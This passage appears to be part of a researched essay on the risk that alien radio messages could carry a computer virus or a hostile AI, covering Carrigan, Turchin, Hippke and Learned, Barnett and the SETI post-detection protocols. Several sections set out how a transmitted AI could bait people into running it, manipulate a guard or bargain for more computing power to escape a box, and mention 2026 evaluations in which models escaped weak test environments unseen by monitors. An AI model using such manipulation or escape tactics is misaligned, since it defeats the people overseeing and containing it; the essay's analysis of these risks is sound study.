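The same delay reduces a figure that Carrigan used. He observed that Earth's early broadcasts had travelled some fifty light years, far enough to reach about 400 stars, and that somebody there might already have replied. Because a reply has to travel back, only senders within 25 light years could have heard those broadcasts and got an answer to us by then. A sphere of that radius has an eighth of the volume, and so contains about fifty of the stars. This limit matters less if the senders broadcast to everyone, since they need not have heard of us.

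In reply to Carrigan, Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, told Space.com that radio searches average the incoming signal over seconds or even minutes. This makes a faint transmission easier to notice but erases any detailed content. At Carrigan's rate, averaging over one second would blend 100,000 bits into a single measurement of strength, destroying any virus they contained. Shostak acknowledged that this was less true of optical searches, which look for flashes of laser light and could in principle record a long series of ones and zeros.

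Averaging protects astronomers only while they are searching. Once they have found an artificial signal, they will want to read it and will use equipment that can record every bit. Shostak also doubted that beings so far ahead of us would consider us suitable targets. He may be right, but he was guessing about their motives, so this argument is weaker than his point about the receivers.

### When the recipients supply the computer

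These objections rule out the message virus, at least when the sender knows nothing about the receiving machines, but they do not apply to a Trojan-horse message. Leech's enormous numbers all come from the sender's ignorance of the computer. Hoyle's senders do not have to guess, because their message includes the computer's design. People today would not need to build new hardware, because they could write an emulator, a program that makes an ordinary computer behave like the one in the message.

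A reader made this objection in a comment on Gilster's post in January 2006. The reader thought it unfortunate that Carrigan had framed his theory mainly in terms of a virus, and added that a signal that worked as one would be strong evidence that it came from Earth. The reader found a Trojan horse "more conceptually coherent". A sender could describe any computer, along with code too vast or obscure for anyone to make safe. Running the code on one isolated machine would pose little direct threat, the reader wrote, but once the discoverers published the signal, people worldwide would soon run it. The reader expected honest senders to keep their messages fairly simple, since they would probably foresee this worry.

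Honest senders may find it hard to keep their messages simple. McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, considered why aliens might put programs in their messages, and compared an interstellar link to a wireless network with extreme delays. Even at the nearest star, a question and its answer would take eight years. A program can respond to its readers immediately, so friendly senders have a good reason to include one, and under a rule against running any alien code, much of what they sent would be lost.

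An alien program inside an emulator would at first know nothing about the rest of the machine, so breaking out by force would pose something like the problem Leech described. But much of that problem was the lack of feedback. Leech noted that attackers who know nothing about a program can sometimes break into it if they can watch how it reacts. A program already running on Earth might be able to try something, see the result and try again within a fraction of a second. It could also ask its operators for what it wanted, as Hoyle's computer does.

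This would require a program that can learn and people who understand the message well enough to run it. Lem's scientists never understand theirs that well. The technical replies to Carrigan do not show that either condition is impossible.

### Which danger did Carrigan mean?

Carrigan did not separate the two dangers, and most of his readers thought, with good reason, that he meant a virus. He called his first paper "The Ultimate Hacker", discussed in its abstract whether a signal could contaminate a terrestrial computer, and said that the receiver needed virus protection. In the same abstract he noted the main objection, that the peculiar logic and code of Earth's computers are "an impenetrable firewall", and promised ways to probe it. Leech's calculation suggests that the firewall is about as good as its proponents thought.

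But a virus does not need an advertisement or clear instructions for unpacking it. Those parts of Carrigan's argument only make sense if people cooperate with the message. The comparison with Odysseus also fits a Trojan horse better, because the Sirens' victims steer towards them willingly. Leech himself mentions that Carrigan's paper considers the domination of the planet by remote control, which is closer to Hoyle's plot than to an ordinary computer virus. Carrigan therefore used the virus for his most urgent warning, about SETI@home, but relied on something like a Trojan horse to explain why anyone would let a message in.

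In *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, Turchin says that Carrigan changed his mind. According to Turchin, Carrigan first warned about SETI@home, met tough criticism from programmers, and then wrote a second article about large messages and bait. The dates do not fit this account very well, because Carrigan was already talking about the lure and the built-in decoder in 2003 and was still warning about SETI@home in 2005. He seems to have held both ideas throughout.

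By 2010 Carrigan was more cautious. In *Starry Messages* he repeated that a message might have a malevolent agenda, but acknowledged that many people considered the "SETI Hacker" conjecture "deeply flawed".

### The Siren Stars and the question of Hoyle

Carrigan had been thinking about dangerous messages for more than thirty years before his first paper on them. He and his wife, the artist Nancy Carrigan, wrote *The Siren Stars*, which the magazine *Analog* serialised from March to May 1970. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Carrigan, Richard A*, the first intelligent messages from another star present a dire challenge in the story, and a clean-cut team of scientists deals with it "rather ponderously". In the publisher's description on PaperBackSwap's *The Siren Stars* page, the danger comes from reading the message. A man starts to read a printed copy, and the first lines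 seem harmless, but then he notices a strange melody in the words and something stirs deep in his mind.

This is quite unlike *A for Andromeda*, because nobody in the scene builds a machine and the message acts directly on whoever reads it. It is closer to a message virus with the human brain as the computer, and it raises the same difficulty, since the senders would need to know how human brains work. Carrigan returned to the title in his second paper, where he imagined tying the chief astronomer to the receiving tower before she could hear "the song of the siren star".

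In 2006, Gilster wrote that Carrigan's argument recalled both *A for Andromeda* and Carrigan's own novel. Twenty years later, Cooper also discussed Carrigan and Hoyle together. He took Carrigan to be concerned with viruses, and credited Hoyle with the first fictional example of a downloaded artificial intelligence, which Cooper considered a far greater risk.

Carrigan's known references do not include *A for Andromeda*. The nine works he cited in *The Ultimate Hacker* include Cocconi and Morrison's article and a report on returning samples from space, but nothing by Hoyle and no fiction. Carrigan may have acknowledged Hoyle in the 2006 paper, but Gilster does not say whether he did. Carrigan did know Hoyle's scientific work. The last of the eighty references in *Starry Messages* is to Hoyle's 1954 article on how stars make the elements from carbon to nickel.

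## The argument about alien AI sent by radio, 2013 to 2026

Leech and others had shown that aliens could hardly break into a computer they knew nothing about. Alexey Turchin also found such a break-in implausible, but thought the senders could easily get human help. He published his argument online in March 2013 and revised it in 2018. Both versions open with the plot of *A for Andromeda* and list Hoyle first in their references, but Turchin seems not to have got the idea from Hoyle. He wrote in 2013 that he had noticed the danger only after a year of thinking about global risks every day, and that he then found four earlier authors with similar conclusions.

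### The parts of a SETI-attack

Turchin's SETI-attack has five parts: a beacon, an introduction to the senders' language, bait, a plan for a simple computer, and a program for that computer. Only the program is essential, and the other parts are there to get people to run it.

The beacon only has to attract attention. It could be a star whose light the senders block in an obviously artificial pattern. Astronomers who notice it will point radio telescopes at it, as they did when the star KIC 8462852 dimmed strangely. They will find a weaker, repeating signal. This signal starts with pictures, sent line by line as in early television, with a marker at the end of each line. Some show transistors, resistors and capacitors, each beside a symbol. The senders then use the symbols to draw a circuit diagram.

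Turchin thought that anyone with a radio receiver would recognise the parts, but this is doubtful because a component's shape depends on how people manufacture it, and the radios of 1920 had no transistors. The recipients may not need the diagram, though. A Turing machine only reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, yet it can carry out any computation given enough time and tape. Turchin argued that people would recognise code for such a simple machine and could emulate the machine on an ordinary computer.

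The bait might be cures and cheap energy, or a warning about an enemy that only a galactic alliance can resist. The senders might also promise each recipient power over the others. In Gizmodo's *Is SETI at risk of downloading a malicious virus from outer space?* (2012), Andrew Siemion, then a doctoral student working on SETI at Berkeley, doubted that humanity would blindly follow alien blueprints and expected trust to grow over many thousands of years. But Turchin's scenario could happen without humanity as a whole agreeing to it. A government that heard of the message would fear that a rival was already using it, and if tens of thousands of people had the program, somebody would run it out of curiosity.

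Once running, the AI takes over and retransmits the message, much as in Moravec's scenario.

### Would most signals be hostile?

Turchin's main addition to Moravec's argument was an estimate of how common such signals might be. Suppose there are *H* healthy civilisations and *I* infected ones, and each infected one sends *k* times as many signals as a healthy one. The chance that a given signal is hostile is then *kI* / (*kI* + *H*). In 2018, Turchin put *k* at ten million. With ten million healthy civilisations, the chance is then 50% if there is one infected civilisation and 91% if there are ten.

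He got *k* by comparing budgets. People spend less than a million dollars on sending messages to aliens, which he estimated at a hundred-millionth of humanity's resources, whereas an infected civilisation would use most of its energy to transmit. In 2013 he had got a ratio of one million by using the budget for SETI, which was the wrong one because SETI listens for signals rather than sending them.

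The formula is sound, but the value of *k* is based on the habits of one young civilisation. The Cyclops team expected older civilisations to run beacons for newcomers. If healthy civilisations spent a ten-thousandth of their resources on such beacons, *k* could be at most ten thousand, and one infected civilisation among ten million would send fewer than one in a thousand of all signals.

Spending is also a poor guide to what listeners hear. A broadcast with ten million times the power reaches about 3,200 times as far. If listeners were spread evenly through endless space, its audience would be 32 billion times as large. But if an ordinary beacon already reaches the whole galaxy, the extra power adds no listeners there.

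The formula also takes for granted that an infected civilisation exists. Turchin argued that one was enough to start the process, anywhere within several billion light years. He nevertheless thought that humans were probably alone in the visible universe. In 2013 he multiplied six guesses to get the chance that a SETI-attack would cause human extinction this century:

| Condition | Turchin's guess |
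|---|---|
| Civilisations exist within radio range | 10% |
| An AI small enough to transmit is possible | 90% |
| Some civilisation in range sends or relays attacks | 50% |
| People find the signal while still vulnerable | 50% |
| The attack succeeds | 90% |
| It kills everyone | 80% |

Multiplying the guesses gives 1.62%, which Turchin rounded to 1%, and he thought the result might be wrong by a factor of ten. The fourth guess seems much too high. He expected people to be vulnerable only until about 2030, when an AI of their own might protect them, and decades of searching had found nothing. Civilisations that spend most of their energy on signals ought to be easy to notice. In 2018 he acknowledged that competition among SETI-attacks should produce many strong signals from different places, and that astronomers do not see them.

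The idea also appeared briefly in academic work on AI safety. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorted dangerous systems by what made them dangerous and when. He mentioned an AI extracted from a SETI signal in one sentence, grouping it with systems that people might obtain ready-made from an unknown source. He cited Carrigan and Turchin for the idea, but not Hoyle.

### Turchin's rules, and a case for breaking them

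Turchin wanted the discoverers of a signal to reveal its exact origin only to a small group of trustees. He said they should not publish the whole message or store it on a computer connected to the internet, and he opposed running any program or building any machine that a message described. If a message proved dangerous, he wanted governments to ban further downloads and jam the signal with a satellite. He thought the best option was to postpone SETI until humans had built their own strong AI, which could screen messages.

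The rule against running programs is the easiest to defend, since it restricts no one until a message arrives and still allows people to study the code. Secrecy would be harder, because other observatories have to know where a signal comes from before they can confirm it, and Turchin noted that a private dish one to three metres across might then be enough to record a strong one. Secrecy could also increase the suspicion between governments that he feared. The physicist Alexander Panov told him that postponing SETI would not work and that a single international programme would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules.

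Turchin also described a situation in which people should run the program. If 99% of civilisations at our stage die out, and the alien AI is equally likely to save us or kill us, running it would raise our chance of survival from 1% to 50%.

The calculation is correct, but its result depends on both inputs. If people had an 80% chance of surviving without help, they should be more than 80% sure of the AI before running it. Turchin gave no reason for choosing 50%, and his own selection argument suggests a lower figure. Hostile senders would all include a program and claim it was friendly, while many honest senders might send only pictures or text.

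### Why Hippke and Learned distrust every box

In a 2018 paper arguing that decontamination is impossible, Michael Hippke and John Learned began with messages that are easy to handle. One was a 1,902,341-bit puzzle that the astronomer René Heller had composed as a mock alien message. Its bits form black-and-white images that people can print and study, so any harm would have to come from what the images mean.

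But Carrigan had already expected senders to compress larger messages, so recipients would have to run alien code to unpack them. Hippke and Learned added that unpacking could take billions of steps, too many to do by hand. They also noted that even TeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, is a full programming language, so a page of equations could contain a hidden program.

People would need a computer to unpack such a message, but this does not show that the computer would be in danger. An emulator can run the unpacking program, limit its time and memory, and allow it only to produce a file. The problem is harder if the file turns out to be an AI that people want to talk to.

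For that case, Hippke and Learned imagined the safest AI box they could, a computer on the Moon with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer and asks for 10% more computing power. Agreeing would start a trade with no clear limit, even though the first request seems reasonable. The cure might require tiny machines that nobody understands. The AI might tell a guard that it can save his dying daughter. If news of its offers leaked, people might start a cult around it or vote to release it. Evaluations in 2026 gave some support to the worry that a confined AI could escape, because capable human-made models sometimes got out of weak test environments and monitors did not catch every attempt.

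Hippke and Learned also argued that if the AI has some chance of escaping in every period, it will escape eventually. A 1% chance each year becomes a 63% chance over a century. But the keepers could switch the machine off after a year, when the chance of escape would have been only 1%. The argument is good against keeping such an AI running forever, but weaker against a short experiment.

They concluded that a person who would accept no risk should destroy any complex message, but they did not recommend this. They judged the risk very small and the possible benefit very large, without estimating either, and wrote that "we strongly encourage to read an incoming message". They cited both of Carrigan's papers, and *2001: A Space Odyssey* for the idea of a probe buried on the Moon, but they did not cite Hoyle.

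### Barnett and the gap between signals and ships

One reader of Turchin's 2013 article objected that a sufficiently advanced AI would already be spreading at nearly the speed of light, so people would meet its probes before any signal. Turchin replied that probes at 80% of light speed would have filled only 0.8³, or about 51%, of the volume that signals had reached. Another reader answered that probes could use almost any planet, while a signal works only where somebody can receive it.

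In 2022 Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, developed the argument about this gap between aliens' signals and their ships. He started from the economist Robin Hanson's model of "grabby" aliens, who spread outwards and transform everything they reach. If their ships travel at 90% of light speed, the ships have yet to enter 27.1% (1 − 0.9³) of the volume their signals have reached. At 99% of light speed, the share falls to about 3%. Aliens could use signals to take over civilisations in the region the ships have not reached, or to destroy future competitors there.

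Even a small difference in speed between signals and ships leaves plenty of time for an attack. At a distance of 100 million light years, ships travelling at 90% of light speed arrive 11 million years after the first signals.

Barnett saw two strong reasons to believe SETI is safe. Aliens might expand so fast that the gap hardly matters, and if we were in the gap, we could probably see them. In Hanson's model, the regions they occupy would look larger than the full Moon. Aliens who wanted our attention could also have got it by now, using a modest part of one galaxy's energy.

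To explain how the danger could remain, Barnett supposed that the aliens' works might be hard to see and that they might design a message only for civilisations with good computers. If astronomers had received the program in 1932, when Karl Jansky reported the first radio waves from space, they would have had decades to study it before anyone could run it. But this scenario excludes Turchin's conspicuous beacon, and Barnett admitted that it was hard to believe.

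Barnett thought there was about a 99% chance that at least one of these objections makes the risk minimal. If none did, he thought there was a 10% to 20% chance that SETI would cause human extinction within a thousand years. Multiplying that by the remaining 1% gives an overall risk of 0.1% to 0.2%. He warned that the estimate was not robust, and that changing 99% to 99.9% would divide it by ten. One critic put the plausibility of the danger at trillionths of a percent. Barnett did not mention Hoyle, but a later video, for which he wrote the first draft of the script, named *A for Andromeda* as perhaps the first presentation of the idea.

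### Decoding, copying and running the program

Barnett's critics also doubted that people could understand an alien program. Two people who share no language can point at things, but the readers of a signal from a distant star have nothing to point at. In the comments under Turchin's 2013 article, one reader wrote a message in two kinds of flashes that taught arithmetic from scratch, and another worked out enough of it to find mistakes.

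A project called A Sign in Space ran a larger test, releasing a simulated alien message for the public to decode. *Beyond the Beacon* (Garrett, 2026) reports that thousands of people took part. They extracted the signal within days but needed another year to decode the picture in it, a diagram of amino acids. Humans wrote both messages, so real alien ones would probably be harder to decode, though senders who wanted to be understood could include far more lessons.

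The objection about lost bits is weaker, because the senders can repeat the message. A few wrong bits can make a program fail, and the senders cannot know what equipment their listeners use. But if one bit in a thousand arrives wrong at random, taking the majority value for each bit across nine copies leaves about one error in a terabyte. Modern error-correcting codes need much less repetition.

A radio link could also carry a present-day AI. The largest open-weight models, which anyone can download, have a trillion parameters or more. At one byte each, a trillion parameters occupy a terabyte, which would take two and a half years to send at the 100 kilobits per second that Carrigan assumed. A model with four billion parameters would take less than four days. But at the 100 bits per second that Turchin suggested, the terabyte would take about 2,500 years.

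Turchin hoped for something much smaller, a seed AI that would learn and improve itself after it arrived. In 2013 he thought a few hundred kilobytes might be enough, and noted that the genes for a human brain take up at most 15 megabytes. But those genes produce an intelligent adult only with a womb and years of experience. A small seed would likewise have to do most of its learning on the recipients' computers, and might need a great many of them. The senders must therefore transmit a large, finished AI or rely on the recipients to supply the training.

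This makes it less likely that one curious person at home could start the disaster. But companies and governments already own enormous data centres for AI. Garrett warns that some large corporations could pursue a signal alone, with no duty to tell anyone what they found.

### The rules on releasing a message

The International Academy of Astronautics maintains the main post-detection protocol. It adopted the first version in 1989 and a shorter one in 2010. Under the 2010 version, discoverers were to openly report a confirmed signal, and any information content they had found in it, to the public, scientists and the UN Secretary-General. Barnett thought the most obvious change was to require a review before release, so that a malicious message could not go straight onto the internet.

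In 2022, Michael Garrett, an astrophysicist at the University of Manchester, began leading a revision of the 2010 post-detection protocols. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that they invited more than 350 people to comment on a draft and received 30 responses, most of them favourable. The revision covers all detectable signs of alien technology, whereas the 2010 text dealt mainly with radio signals. It also calls for institutions to protect researchers' safety, for archives in at least two places, and for a standing committee to advise after a detection.

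The International Academy of Astronautics' revised *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) keeps the policy of openness. The discoverers' report should still include "any detected information content", and scientists should share the underlying data and code. Nobody should reply before international consultations, but the declaration has no rule about running a program from a message. It mentions "precautionary protocols" only to protect the evidence.

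The new declaration, dated 1 June 2026, replaces the 2010 version. Boyle (2026), in *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'*, reported that the academy's full board had ratified it. Denning, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *A New Version of the SETI Protocols*, announced a lecture on it for 6 October. As of December 2026, it is the current protocol. It is still voluntary, and more detailed guidelines are planned.

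In October 2026 Garrett proposed that one of these should deal with signals that contain usable information. He took Hippke and Learned's warning seriously but rejected leaving a message unread. He also doubted that anyone could control access, since observatories around the world would probably have the data before anybody realised it contained a message. This is a good objection to Turchin's secrecy, but not to a rule against running alien code without a review. Garrett also worried about ordinary mistakes, such as people acting on a fluent but false translation that an AI trained only on human material could produce.

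### Pluribus

The television series *Pluribus* (2025) brought the idea back to a large audience. Astronomers in New Mexico pick up a signal from the star Kepler-22, 600 light years away, that repeats every 78 seconds. The signal contains instructions for an RNA virus. Scientists build the virus, but it escapes from the laboratory and joins everyone on Earth, except 13 people who are immune, into a single mind.

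The message would be easy to send. A coronavirus has about 30,000 letters of RNA, which could be sent in 78 seconds at under 800 bits per second. But Cooper, in his January 2026 article about the series, noted that viruses on Earth are closely adapted to their hosts, so one designed by aliens would probably not affect humans. Leech made the equivalent objection about computer viruses. Hoyle's computer avoids the problem by questioning its builders first.

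Cooper named *A for Andromeda* as an earlier treatment of the danger, as Gizmodo had in 2012. Garrett told him the concern was "legitimate". Garrett thought scientists might study a downloaded AI in quarantine, but that some risk of an outside connection would probably remain. He also saw a possible benefit, since a friendly civilisation might send a language model that could tell us about its world. Cooper compared the risk to that of crossing a road carefully. He was more worried that governments would fight over a valuable message or keep it to themselves.
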